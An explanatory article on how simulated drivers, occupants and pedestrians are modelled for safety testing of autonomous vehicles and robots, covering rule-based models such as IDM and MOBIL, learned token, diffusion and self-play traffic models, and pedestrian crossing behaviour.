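# Modelling people in simulators that test autonomous vehicles and robots

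## What simulated people are for in safety testing

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus whose software does some or all of the driving. Developers test these vehicles on public roads and closed tracks, but they do much of the testing in simulation, where a computer program supplies the road, the traffic and the sensor signals. Makers of robots that work close to people also test in simulation. Both kinds of simulation need simulated people, which are software models that stand in for humans, such as a driver in the next lane, a pedestrian at the kerb or a worker who hands a part to a robot arm. If a model behaves unlike the human it replaces, the vehicle or robot may pass a test that it would have failed with a real person, or the reverse.

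Safety testing relies heavily on simulation because real driving produces evidence slowly. Serious crashes are rare, and Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, note that random road tests would have to cover extremely large distances to reach statistical significance. Each change to the driving software also casts doubt on whether earlier test results still apply. Developers therefore use scenario-based testing, in which they choose situations likely to cause trouble and put the vehicle through each one many times with slightly different speeds and distances. A simulator can do this cheaply and without endangering anyone, and it can repeat a run exactly.

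### One merging car, from start to finish

Geller and colleagues describe the parts of such a test. A scenario description sets up the road and its users. A simulation core tracks where everything is and moves the clock forward. The system under test, the vehicle whose behaviour the test examines, runs its driving software in the greatest detail. Traffic agents are the simulated road users around it, and they usually run on much simpler software. A test manager starts the runs and evaluates the results. Ransiek, Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation*, distinguish a scene, which is a snapshot of the road and everything on it, from a scenario, which is a sequence of scenes linked by what the road users do. A rollout is one run from the starting scene to the end.

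Suppose that the system under test is travelling along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when a car from the slip road, doing 20 metres per second, pulls in 15 metres ahead. The usual first measure of danger is time to collision, the seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction:

time to collision = 15 m ÷ (25 − 20) m/s = 3 seconds

The rollout then advances in small steps, perhaps a tenth of a second each. At every step, the core sends the vehicle's software what its sensors would detect, and sends the merging driver's software the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Each program returns a command to brake, accelerate or steer. The core moves both cars accordingly and starts the next step.

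If the merging driver holds a steady speed, the system under test can avoid contact by braking at once at a little under 1 metre per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice. If the driver is frightened by the headlights in the mirror and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the system under test must brake at nearly 4. Time to collision at the moment of the merge is 3 seconds in both rollouts, because it is calculated without braking. The road, the speeds and the starting gap are identical, so the difference in difficulty comes entirely from the simulated person.

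When the rollout ends, the test manager compares the log with a pass criterion. The simplest is "no contact", but it is a poor guide when a crash was unavoidable. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) takes two better options from a draft international standard. Testers can limit how often hazardous events may happen over many hours of operation, or they can require the vehicle to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver would have prevented. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, combines the two: it compares its vehicle with a model of a human driver across groups of related scenarios, because it considers beating the model in every variation infeasible. This driver model is another simulated person in the test, but it is used only for comparison and never shares the road with the vehicle.

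### Traffic agent, reference driver, user model

The merging driver in the example is a traffic agent. A simulated human who replaces the system under test in a rerun of the same merge is a reference driver, used to show what a person would have done. The automated car may also have an occupant with their hands off the wheel, whom it prompts to take over when the merge is too difficult for it. The software that simulates this occupant is a user model, the term for any simulated person who operates, supervises, rides in or works with the system under test.

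Researchers on traffic simulation tend to list only two of these jobs, behaviour references and simulated traffic. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) do so in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, as does the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). User models come from a separate literature on how drivers take back control. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) explicitly exclude these transitions from their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. A tester who reads only about traffic can easily miss the need to model the person in the seat.

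Simulated people need different qualities for different jobs. Those that act as traffic should make the kinds of mistakes people make. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (2022) gives the example of a simulated car in front that never reacts late or brakes too hard. Following it is safer than following a human driver, so the encounter turns out differently from a real one. According to the same paper, a model probably doesn't need every detail of human vision and decision-making to fix this. It does need to react late and brake too hard about as often as people do.

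Matching average human behaviour is not enough for safety testing. Mohammad and colleagues compared two general-purpose language models from 2025 with people in a laboratory experiment. Pairs of people sat at linked driving simulators and controlled the speed of two cars approaching a merge, with no rule about who should go first. They collided in 2.83% of trials and left an average gap of 3.85 metres at the merge. When language models controlled the speed instead, OpenAI's o3 never crashed but left an average gap of 9.28 metres. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro left 3.84 metres but crashed in about a quarter of its trials. Its average could still match the human one because the averages exclude trials that ended in a collision. A tester who checked only the average gap would therefore have judged Gemini 2.5 Pro an excellent match for human merging. The task was simplified and had no steering, so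 2.83% is not an estimate of how often people crash on real slip roads, and newer models may do better.

A reference driver, by contrast, represents a chosen standard of driving. Waymo's 2022 model represents a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Kusano and colleagues fitted it to human data but acknowledge that nobody in the present driving population performs at this level, since all drivers look away some of the time. They defend the choice by arguing that people reasonably expect each other to drive sober and pay attention. Waymo (2026) describes its newer reference driver, ReD, as "careful and competent" and likens its role to that of a crash-test dummy, except that ReD models behaviour rather than the body. UN Regulation 157 also contains benchmark drivers for approving automated systems, and Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human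 benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, ask how competent and careful these really are.

Swapping the two models undermines both tests. If the always-attentive reference driver controls the merging car, the car never cuts in carelessly, so the test is too easy. The system under test can also pass by being no worse than someone who was looking at a phone if the reference is an ordinary, sometimes distracted driver.

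The most important things to model about the user are how long they take to respond and what they understand by then. In the example merge, with 3 seconds to collision, an occupant who needs 2 seconds to look up and find the brake has 1 second left, and an occupant who needs 4 is too late. A model that used only a single typical delay would miss the people for whom the handover fails. McDonald argues in the review *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* that simulating these transitions may help designers make them safer, but only if the driver models are accurate. The user's timing matters in a similar way around robots, for example when a person passes an object to a robot's gripper or assembles something with the robot.

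### Recordings and reactions

The obvious way to obtain a realistic traffic agent is to copy a real one. In log replay, the simulator moves simulated people exactly as real people moved in a recording, whatever the system under test does. Ransiek and colleagues describe most traffic agents as a function from observations to actions, *a* = *f*(*o*), so what an agent does depends on what it perceives. For a replayed agent, the function is *a* = *f*(*T*), where *T* is the recorded trajectory. This function does not take observations as input, so the system under test cannot influence what the agent does.

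This does no harm as long as the tested vehicle drives much as the recording car did. But suppose that in the recorded merge, the driver of the recording car slowed to let the other car in, and the system under test keeps its speed. The tested vehicle is then alongside when the other car reaches the end of the slip road. A real driver would probably see it and wait, but the replayed car follows its recorded path and hits the vehicle's side. If the system under test instead brakes harder than the original driver did, the replayed car behind runs into it, because the recorded driver had no reason to slow down. Either collision is little evidence of how the vehicle would have fared among people who could see it. Ransiek and colleagues call the growing mismatch simulation drift. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that replay inflates collision rates but undercounts the collisions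 that the tested vehicle causes.

The remedy is closed-loop simulation, in which each party's next move depends on what the others have just done. Not every source uses the term this way. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the driving benchmark nuPlan, calls a simulation closed-loop if the tested vehicle can depart from the recording, even when everyone around it is still replaying recorded movements, and warns that such a run "quickly diverges". The others respond to the vehicle only when the simulation uses what the paper calls "reactive agents".

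When traffic agents react, someone has to specify how, and the resulting errors tend to be the opposite of those in replay. Ransiek and colleagues judge that replayed road users seem more aggressive than real ones because they never give way, while agents that follow simple rules are too accommodating and often stop to avoid a collision. Testers sometimes compromise by letting one car, such as the one on the slip road, make its own decisions while the rest are replayed. This keeps the test repeatable but allows some drift in the background traffic. The nuPlan developers also compromised, making the other vehicles reactive but not the pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour they considered often uncooperative and therefore hard to model.

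### The long tail and the least mature component

Even a perfect copy of everyday merging would leave out the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together cause much of the danger. For illustration, if there were a thousand kinds of odd event on the road, and a vehicle met each kind once in ten million kilometres, it would meet one of them about every ten thousand kilometres. On the slip road, one such event might be a driver who stops at the end of the lane and gets out to pick up something that has fallen off the roof. A recording is unlikely to contain any particular event of this kind, so a model trained on recordings will have few or no examples to learn from. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the nuPlan simulator with actions of this sort, including getting in and out of vehicles and picking up or putting down objects.

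Researchers were concerned about the quality of simulated people before most of these tools existed. In 2018 Markkula, Romano, Madigan and colleagues wrote in *Models of Human Decision-Making as Tools for Estimating and Optimizing Impacts* that the components that generate the behaviour of people in or around automated vehicles were the "least mature" in virtual testing. Their two examples were a pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of an automated vehicle and a driver taking over from one in an emergency. Researchers had studied both extensively but still lacked models ready for use in a simulator. This may be partly because of how they had built their existing models. According to the University of Leeds, in *Lack of simulations hampering driverless vehicle revolution*, most of these models predicted behaviour statistically from large datasets, and researchers had typically not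 analysed them at the level of detailed behaviour, such as hesitation when it is unclear who should go first.

Researchers now have far better models of drivers than in 2018, but Rahmani and colleagues report that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA still typically move other vehicles by simple rules or by replay. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) finds that simulated pedestrians also rely on rules and simple controllers. It warns of distribution shift when a vehicle trained among such pedestrians encounters real ones, meaning that the situations it meets in use differ from those it learned from.

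*Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving* (Cornelisse, 2025) describes a workshop on computational models of road users, held in Baden-Baden, Germany, on 30 September 2025 as part of the IEEE International Automated Vehicle Validation Conference. Cornelisse was one of the organisers, but the account is personal and does not claim to speak for the participants. It reports that the field is "getting quite good at" modelling ordinary driving, and that training traffic agents in closed loop makes them much easier to control. Models have also made progress on conflicts between road users in small, controlled settings, but extending this to rare, high-stakes situations remains difficult, probably because the data are sparse and sensitive and because people respond to such situations in very different ways.

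Cornelisse thinks the field has a fairly clear idea of which aspects of human-like behaviour matter and how to measure them. But the best-known benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, combines its measurements into a single realism score, and Cornelisse finds it hard to tell how much better 0.78 is than 0.76. The write-up also recommends more benchmarks and datasets devoted to conflicts and rare situations, where a high score for ordinary driving is least reassuring to a tester.

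## Building simulated drivers

A simulated driver needs a rule that turns the positions and speeds of the traffic around it into its next movement. Engineers can write that rule as an equation, or they can train a neural network on recordings of real traffic or through practice in a simulator. Each approach produces drivers with characteristic faults, few of which resemble those of real people. A tester who knows these faults can judge whether a vehicle passed because it drove well or because the simulated drivers could not create difficult situations.

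### The Intelligent Driver Model

The standard equation for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing set it out in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), where they used it to reproduce traffic jams from German motorways. It controls speed but not steering. At every step it takes the car's speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car ahead and the closing speed Δ*v*, and returns an acceleration:

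acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*D*/*s*)²]

*D* = *s*₀ + *v* × *T* + (*v* × Δ*v*) ÷ (2 × √(*a* × *b*))

*D* is the gap the driver wants. The other symbols are settings that describe the driver: the desired speed *v*₀, the time headway *T* (how many seconds behind the next car the driver likes to stay), the minimum gap *s*₀ in standing traffic, the maximum acceleration *a*, the comfortable braking rate *b*, and an exponent δ that controls how the acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed. On an empty road, the last term of the first equation vanishes, and the car speeds up until *v* reaches *v*₀. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows until the car brakes.

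Take a driver doing 20 m/s who would like to do 30 and is closing at 5 m/s on the car ahead. Let the headway be 1.5 seconds, the minimum gap 2 metres, the maximum acceleration 1 m/s², the comfortable braking rate 2 m/s² and the exponent 4. The desired gap is then

*D* = 2 + 20 × 1.5 + (20 × 5) ÷ (2 × √2) = 2 + 30 + 35.4 = 67.4 m

If the actual gap is 40 metres, the acceleration is

1 − (20/30)⁴ − (67.4/40)² = 1 − 0.2 − 2.8 = −2.0 m/s²

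so the driver brakes at the comfortable rate. At a gap of 15 metres the last term grows to 20.2, and the result is −19.4 m/s². Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, take 8 m/s² as the most that is physically possible, so the equation calls for more than twice what the tyres can deliver. The situation hardly requires it. The last column of this table gives the steady braking that would just avoid contact if the car ahead held its speed.

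| Gap | Time to collision | IDM braking | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 15 s | 0.0 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |
| 40 m | 8 s | 2.0 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| 25 m | 5 s | 6.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 3 s | 19.4 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |

The overreaction is deliberate. A car travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *s* would just stop in time if it braked at a steady rate of *v*²/(2*s*). Treiber and colleagues show that the IDM brakes at roughly the square of this rate divided by the comfortable rate. If the comfortable rate is 2 m/s² and stopping in time takes 1 m/s², the car brakes at only 0.5 m/s² and has to brake harder later. If stopping in time takes 4 m/s², the car brakes at 8 m/s² and soon needs less. In both cases the braking settles towards the comfortable rate and the car never crashes. According to Kesting and colleagues, the braking term prevents a crash even if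 the car ahead makes a full emergency stop. Real drivers assume that this won't happen, which is why many of them follow less than a second behind the next car.

The equation also has no reaction time, so an IDM driver brakes in the same time step that the gap becomes too small. Suppose a person 15 metres behind the slower car in the example looks away for 2 seconds and keeps their speed. The gap falls to 5 metres, and they must then brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid contact. If they look away for 3 seconds, they hit the car. An IDM driver never gets into either situation because it never looks away.

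This matters most for the car behind the system under test. Unlike a replayed car, an IDM car there always stops in time, even if it has to brake harder than any real car could, so testers never see that needlessly sharp braking by the system is dangerous. Testers can cap the braking at a physical maximum, as Kesting and colleagues did in their simulations, and can imitate a reaction time by updating the driver's decision less often. With these changes the model can crash, so it represents a human driver better.

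Kesting and colleagues also produced a version of the IDM that brakes less harshly, for use in adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. It compares the IDM's braking with the braking needed if the car ahead keeps its present acceleration. If the IDM's braking is much harder, the new version brakes at about the needed rate plus the comfortable rate. In the example above, this gives about 3 m/s² at 15 metres instead of 19 m/s². In their simulation, when another car cut in 10 metres ahead at the same speed, the original model reached the 8 m/s² braking limit, while the new version braked at no more than 2 m/s². The new version still assumes that drivers react without delay.

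The IDM needs very little computation and no training data. Its settings are easy to interpret, so a tester can create a tailgater by shortening *T*, or a lorry by using Kesting and colleagues' values of 85 km/h for desired speed, 2 seconds for headway and half a car's acceleration. It is therefore a sensible choice for background traffic and early checks of new software, where speed and repeatability matter more than realism. It is a poor choice when the result depends on how a particular person would respond. Rahmani and colleagues judge that such models capture aggregate traffic behaviour but are less able to represent the variation between individual drivers.

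### Changing lanes with MOBIL

Since the IDM doesn't steer, simulators usually run its cars along the centre of a lane, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes for the nuPlan simulator. The model also responds only to the car ahead in its own lane, and it can yield far too readily to that car. At a junction in *nuPlan-R* (2025), an IDM car always forced its way through because the equation didn't include the tested vehicle coming from the side.

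MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes", lets IDM cars change lanes. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, set two conditions for a change. It must not force the car that would end up behind, the new follower, to brake harder than a safe limit. It must also bring enough benefit:

own gain + *p* × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

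Each gain is a driver's IDM acceleration after the lane change minus that before it, and *p* is a politeness factor. Suppose a driver would gain 1 m/s² by moving over, while the new follower would lose 1.5 and the old follower would gain 0.2. With a threshold of 0.2, a driver with no politeness (*p* = 0) changes lane, because 1 is more than 0.2. A driver who counts others equally (*p* = 1) stays, because 1 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3.

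MOBIL takes as little computation as the IDM but inherits its caution. In the slip-road merge described earlier, a car doing 20 m/s pulls in 15 metres ahead of a vehicle doing 25 m/s. With the driver settings used above, the IDM predicts that the vehicle behind would have to brake at about 31 m/s². MOBIL therefore rules out the merge under any reasonable safe limit, although a real driver might attempt it and the vehicle behind could avoid contact by braking lightly. A tester who relies on IDM and MOBIL traffic will never see this cut-in unless they script it or loosen the limit.

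The lane-change settings are also hard to check against real driving. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) found too few lane changes in the highD motorway recordings to estimate MOBIL's settings reliably, and used standard values from the literature instead. Treiber and Kesting deliberately left out complicated traffic rules and the planning that precedes a lane change. MOBIL suits a motorway where cars need to overtake occasionally, but is of little use in a test about how people negotiate a merge.

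### Copying recorded drivers

Neural networks can pick up yielding, cutting in and much else that engineers would struggle to write down. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, developers split recordings into pairs, each consisting of an observation *o* and the action *a* that the driver took. They then adjust the network π to minimise its average error over all *N* pairs:

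average error = (1/*N*) × Σ ℓ(π(*o*), *a*)

where ℓ measures how far the network's prediction is from the recorded action.

The recordings show only positions that human drivers reached, but in simulation the network has to drive from positions it reached itself. If it steers half a degree off course at 20 m/s, the car is almost 90 centimetres out of place after five seconds, enough to put its wheels on the line in many lanes. People correct such drift early, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it. The network's next predictions are therefore worse and take the car still further from the training data, until the car leaves the road or hits something.

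More data delays the problem. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a network by behaviour cloning on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Singapore. Only 55% of the cars it controlled reached their destinations, compared with 88% of cars that retraced the recorded human paths as closely as the simulator's fixed set of movements allowed. The researchers attribute the gap to the small dataset, since imitation becomes robust only with much larger and more varied datasets.

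A classic remedy is to let the network drive and ask an expert what to do in each position it reaches. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, point out that traffic recordings include no expert to ask. Developers can instead nudge recorded cars off their paths and add invented recoveries, but the recoveries may not resemble what a person would do, and they are hard to devise for busy scenes with pedestrians and cyclists.

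### Trajectories as tokens

Plain behaviour cloning can also fail at a fork in the road. If half the recorded drivers went left and half went right, a network that predicts a single path and minimises its average error will steer between the two. Similarly, many different words can follow the same sentence, so language models give every word in a vocabulary a probability. *Trajeglish* (2023) applied this method to traffic. In *SMART*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) developed it into a model that came first in that year's Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge.

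The vocabulary consists of short movements called tokens. To build it, Wu and colleagues cut the recorded trajectories into half-second pieces, grouped similar pieces with a clustering method called k-disks, and kept a representative piece from each group as a token. The open-source version of SMART has 2,048 tokens. A program then rewrites every recorded trajectory as a sequence of tokens, choosing the closest match for each half-second.

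The program measures each match from where the previous token ended rather than from the real car's position. Suppose a car covers 9.7 metres every half-second and the vocabulary offers only 9.5 or 10 metres. The first token is 9.5, which is 0.2 metres short. The real car next reaches 19.4 metres, which is 9.9 metres from where the first token ended, so the second token is 10. The third is 9.5 and ends at 29 metres, 0.1 metres short of the real position. If the program had matched each half-second separately, it would have chosen 9.5 all three times and fallen 0.6 metres behind.

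SMART then learns to predict each vehicle's next token from its earlier tokens, the tokens of nearby vehicles and the shape of the road, which is also cut into pieces. In a simulation, it gives every token a probability for each vehicle and draws one, then moves all the vehicles and repeats the process half a second later. At the fork, it can give half the probability to tokens that bear left and half to tokens that bear right, so a car goes left in some rollouts and right in others, but never drives between the two branches.

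SMART's errors still compound. To train it to recover, Wu and colleagues sometimes replaced a recorded token with a slightly wrong one. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues found that this random noise did not improve realism on the Waymo challenge, probably because the errors it introduces differ from the ones the model makes when it drives. They proposed an alternative called CAT-K, for "closest among top-K".

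In CAT-K, the model drives during training, but its choices are restricted. At each step, the program takes the 32 tokens that the model considers most likely and uses the one that ends closest to where the real car went. It then trains the model to predict whichever token in the whole vocabulary would best bring the car back to the recorded path. The restriction matters at junctions, where an unrestricted model might go straight on when the real driver turned left. The "correction" would then send the car across the junction towards a road it had already passed. When Zhang, Karkus and colleagues let the model draw freely from its five most likely tokens, its realism score fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

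Training with CAT-K improved realism more than using a bigger model did. A version of SMART with 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, scored 0.7702 for realism after CAT-K training, while a version with 102 million scored 0.7614 without it. Training took about 80 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, two-thirds of it for the initial behaviour cloning. Running SMART takes much less time, an average of under 10 milliseconds per step according to Wu and colleagues.

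Tokens also distort acceleration. The car in the example above moved at a steady 19.4 m/s, but its tokens imply speeds of 19, 20 and 19 m/s, as if the driver kept tapping the pedals. The vocabulary also allows larger jumps. If a 10-metre token follows a 7-metre one, the car gains 6 m/s in half a second. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found physically infeasible accelerations at a rate of 9.7% for SMART and 10.3% for CAT-K, compared with 0.2% for the recordings. A system under test that judges other drivers' intentions from their acceleration may respond to these jumps as if they were deliberate.

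*TrajTok* (2025) addresses this fault by changing the vocabulary. A vocabulary taken directly from recordings reproduces their gaps and measurement noise, so it may contain a sharp swerve to the left without the matching swerve to the right. TrajTok's vocabulary is more symmetrical and covers possible movements more evenly. In the *ReactSim-Bench* comparison, TrajTok's rate of infeasible accelerations was 3.2%, a third of SMART's.

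These models are the best general choice when a test needs ordinary traffic that behaves like the traffic in a large set of recordings. They transfer to new places to some extent. A SMART model trained only on nuPlan data scored 0.72 on Waymo's scenes, against 0.76 for one trained on those scenes. Their reactions are less dependable than their realism scores suggest, since they collided more than ten times as often with a vehicle that left the recorded path as with one they controlled themselves. They also give a tester little control. A tester who needs the car on the slip road to merge late can only rerun the model until the car happens to do so.

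### Diffusion models and guidance

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, give the tester more control. During training, developers add random noise to recorded trajectories, ranging from a little to enough to hide the original completely, and the network learns to remove it. To generate traffic, a program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until it has several seconds of plausible driving. A diffusion model generates those seconds together, whereas SMART generates half a second at a time.

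Because the trajectories take shape gradually, the tester can influence them on the way. This is called guidance. The tester writes a cost that is high when the traffic does something unwanted, for example when the car on the slip road exceeds 15 m/s. After each round of noise removal, the program shifts the trajectories a little in the direction that lowers the cost:

new trajectory = cleaned trajectory − strength × slope of the cost

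The next round of noise removal pulls the result back towards the kind of driving in the recordings. If the tester's request is applied too weakly, it has no effect, and if it is applied too strongly, the car does what was asked but drives as no person would.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe two versions. CTG takes requests written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "always stay below 15 m/s" or "eventually reach the left lane". VBD predicts where each vehicle is going and uses these predictions to guide the noise removal. The same technique can generate hostile behaviour by steering traffic towards a crash.

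Diffusion models vary widely in quality. In *ReactSim-Bench*, VBD's rate of infeasible accelerations was 0.01%, lower than in the recordings, while CTG's was 10.9%. When a vehicle left its recorded path, both models hit it more often than SMART did. Wu and colleagues object that diffusion models predict each vehicle's possible movements without modelling how vehicles affect one another, although VBD was designed to keep a scene consistent. *nuPlan-R* reports that its diffusion-based cars yield at junctions, change lanes, cut in and steer round other vehicles, and that IDM cars do none of these.

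The main drawback of these models is computing time, because every stretch of traffic takes many passes through the network. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues add that the models often perform poorly over long periods. They are most useful for short scenes in which the tester wants to specify one event, such as a late merge, and have the rest of the traffic behave naturally.

### Self-play and its human anchor

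Self-play uses no recordings of human driving, or uses them only as a guide. Every car in the simulator runs a copy of the same network, which starts out driving badly and improves through reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely if they lead to higher rewards. Wang and colleagues use a very simple reward: 1 point for reaching the destination, and minus 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. Because the network trains in closed loop, its mistakes affect what happens next and it learns to recover from them, which removes the main cause of compounding errors.

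Self-play requires a great deal of simulated driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that GigaFlow, a self-play system from 2025, trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres. Training on this scale has become feasible because simulators are now much faster. PufferDrive, the simulator that Distelzweig and colleagues used, runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan.

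Rewarding a network for arriving safely doesn't necessarily make it drive like a person. When Wang and colleagues trained a network from scratch with this kind of reward, nearly all of its cars reached their destinations, but their patterns of speed and acceleration were much less human than those of a network first trained on recordings. Copies of one network can also settle on conventions that people don't share. For example, two cars might pass through a junction centimetres apart because each has learned to drive among cars that behave exactly as it does.

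Researchers therefore anchor self-play to human data. They first train a reference network by imitation, then run self-play with a penalty for departing from it:

objective = reward − λ × KL(reference, current)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the human reference yields half the time and goes half the time in some situation. The divergence is 0.09 if the new network yields 30% of the time, but 1.61 if it yields only 1% of the time, because the network then almost never does something that people often do. With Wang and colleagues' weight of 0.08, a network that departed this far at every step would lose 0.13 points, about a sixth of the penalty for a crash. The anchor therefore allows changes that prevent collisions but discourages pointless ones.

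Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Cornelisse and Vinitsky, who anchored self-play to a single human reference network. In 2025 Cornelisse and colleagues also got strong results from scale alone. After self-play across thousands of Waymo scenes, more than 99% of their cars reached their goals, with very few collisions. SPACeR, also from 2025, uses a reference that covers all the vehicles in a scene together, while each car it trains acts separately. This makes training more stable, which is otherwise difficult because each car's surroundings keep changing as the other cars learn.

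Wang and colleagues' system, NOMAD, uses an anchor to adapt simulated drivers to a city for which no recordings exist. It takes a network trained on human driving in one city, such as Boston, and continues the training by self-play on a map of another, such as Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It needs only the map and rough facts such as speed limits and traffic density. Without this extra training, 42% of the Boston network's cars reached their destinations in Singapore. With it, 87% to 94% did, depending on how much realism the user was willing to give up. The realism score rose from 0.68 to 0.76–0.77, close to the 0.81 of cars that retraced human paths. The extra training took 72 hours of A100 GPU time.

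Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36% to 0.9%, and collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. A network can learn from a map where the lanes go, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map contains little information about local driving culture. It may also leave out cars parked at the kerb. NOMAD is a reasonable source of traffic for a first round of tests in a new city, but it cannot show how the system under test would cope with habits that only local drivers have.

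Self-play networks also drive best among copies of themselves. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one for 100 billion steps, counted across all its cars. It hardly ever caused a collision among copies of itself, but it caused at least ten times as many in IDM traffic, and the rate in IDM traffic did not fall steadily with more training. The system under test will also be unfamiliar to such a network, so a tester should check who was at fault before blaming the system for a crash.

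Varying the reward is one way to widen a network's experience. Following GigaFlow, Distelzweig and colleagues gave each car ten random reward weights at the start of each run and included them in the network's input. After training, a tester can choose the weights to get an aggressive, normal or cautious driver from the same network. This makes self-play attractive for testing a vehicle against a range of driving styles, or in long runs where purely imitative drivers would go wrong. It is less suitable for testing against human error, because penalising collisions during training removes much of the carelessness that causes them.

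### The effect of traffic on the result

The choice of simulated driver can determine which of two systems looks better. Distelzweig and colleagues tested several planners, the software that decides where the vehicle goes, in the same 1,000 randomly chosen scenes while varying the traffic. One planner, PDM, follows rules and cannot change lanes, and another learned to drive by self-play. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a run counts as 0 if the vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal.

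| Traffic | Rule-based planner | Self-play planner |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| SMART | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Log replay | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| Aggressive self-play | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Cautious self-play | 47.7 | 52.3 |

The rule-based planner beats the self-play planner by almost 6 points in IDM traffic but loses to it in both kinds of self-play traffic. Cautious drivers are the hardest for it, because they block its lane as they yield and it cannot get round them. The self-play planner may have benefited from traffic that learned to drive much as it did. The scenes also had no working traffic lights or stop signs, so the scores are weak evidence of how either planner would perform on real roads. The reversal is still a good reason to compare systems in more than one kind of traffic.

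According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hagedorn and colleagues replaced IDM traffic in nuPlan with a learned model in 2025 and found that tests with IDM traffic had overestimated planners' performance. The overestimate varied between planners, so their ranking changed. The 2026 paper warns that part of such a drop in scores can come from the scoring method, because some of nuPlan's measures reward a vehicle for staying close to the recorded human path, which becomes harder to follow when the traffic reacts.

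A practical approach is to run most of the tests in IDM traffic with capped braking, repeat them with a token model trained on local recordings, and add self-play drivers of different styles. If a vehicle passes in one kind of traffic and fails in another, the tester should examine those runs individually, since either the vehicle or the simulated driver may be at fault. Cognitive models of crash avoidance are better suited to tests that depend on a driver noticing a hazard too late, because they represent glances and reaction times directly and let the tester set how long the driver looks away. The IDM does not model attention, and a network trained on recordings reproduces lapses only if the recordings contain enough of them.

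## Building simulated pedestrians

Simulating pedestrians differs from simulating drivers because cars mostly keep to lanes, while a person on foot can stop, turn round or break into a run within a step or two. Pedestrians are also easily killed. Wang's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites official figures in which they account for 361 of 1,464 road deaths in Great Britain. Yet most pedestrian models cover only the decision at the kerb whether to cross, so tests that use them don't show how a vehicle responds to someone who changes their mind halfway across.

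### Ten crossing behaviours

Researchers led from Aalto University in Finland list ten well-documented crossing behaviours in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. Six of them concern the decision to step into the road:

- Pedestrians hesitate at the kerb, and do so more in dense traffic.
- They become impatient, accepting shorter gaps the longer they have waited.
- They cross more readily when the approaching car has a longer time to arrival, the seconds until it reaches the crossing point at its present speed.
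- When the time to arrival is the same, they cross more readily in front of a faster car.
- When a car is giving way, they set off earlier if it approaches slowly.
- They also set off earlier if it stops further from the crossing.

Pedestrians seem to prefer crossing in front of faster cars because they judge gaps partly by distance. A car 3 seconds away is 42 metres off at 50 km/h but only 25 metres off at 30 km/h. This leads them to take more risks with faster cars, which would injure them more severely.

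The other four behaviours happen in the road. People sometimes abandon a crossing and return to the kerb, and when in danger they run forward or step back. On a road with several lanes, they cross in one go when traffic is light. In dense traffic they use "rolling" crossing, taking one lane at a time and waiting between lanes for the next gap. A vehicle that plans to pass behind a walking pedestrian will be heading straight for them if they step back.

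### Gap acceptance as a formula

Gap acceptance is the choice to cross before an approaching vehicle, given the time or distance available. The simplest models treat it as a single yes-or-no choice and calculate its probability with a formula called a logit:

probability of crossing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × gap))

The gap is in seconds, and researchers choose *a* and *b* to match observed crossings. In an invented example, *a* is −6 and *b* is 1.5 per second. At a gap of 3 seconds, *a* + *b* × gap is −1.5, and 18% of people cross. Half cross at 4 seconds, and 82% cross at 5 seconds.

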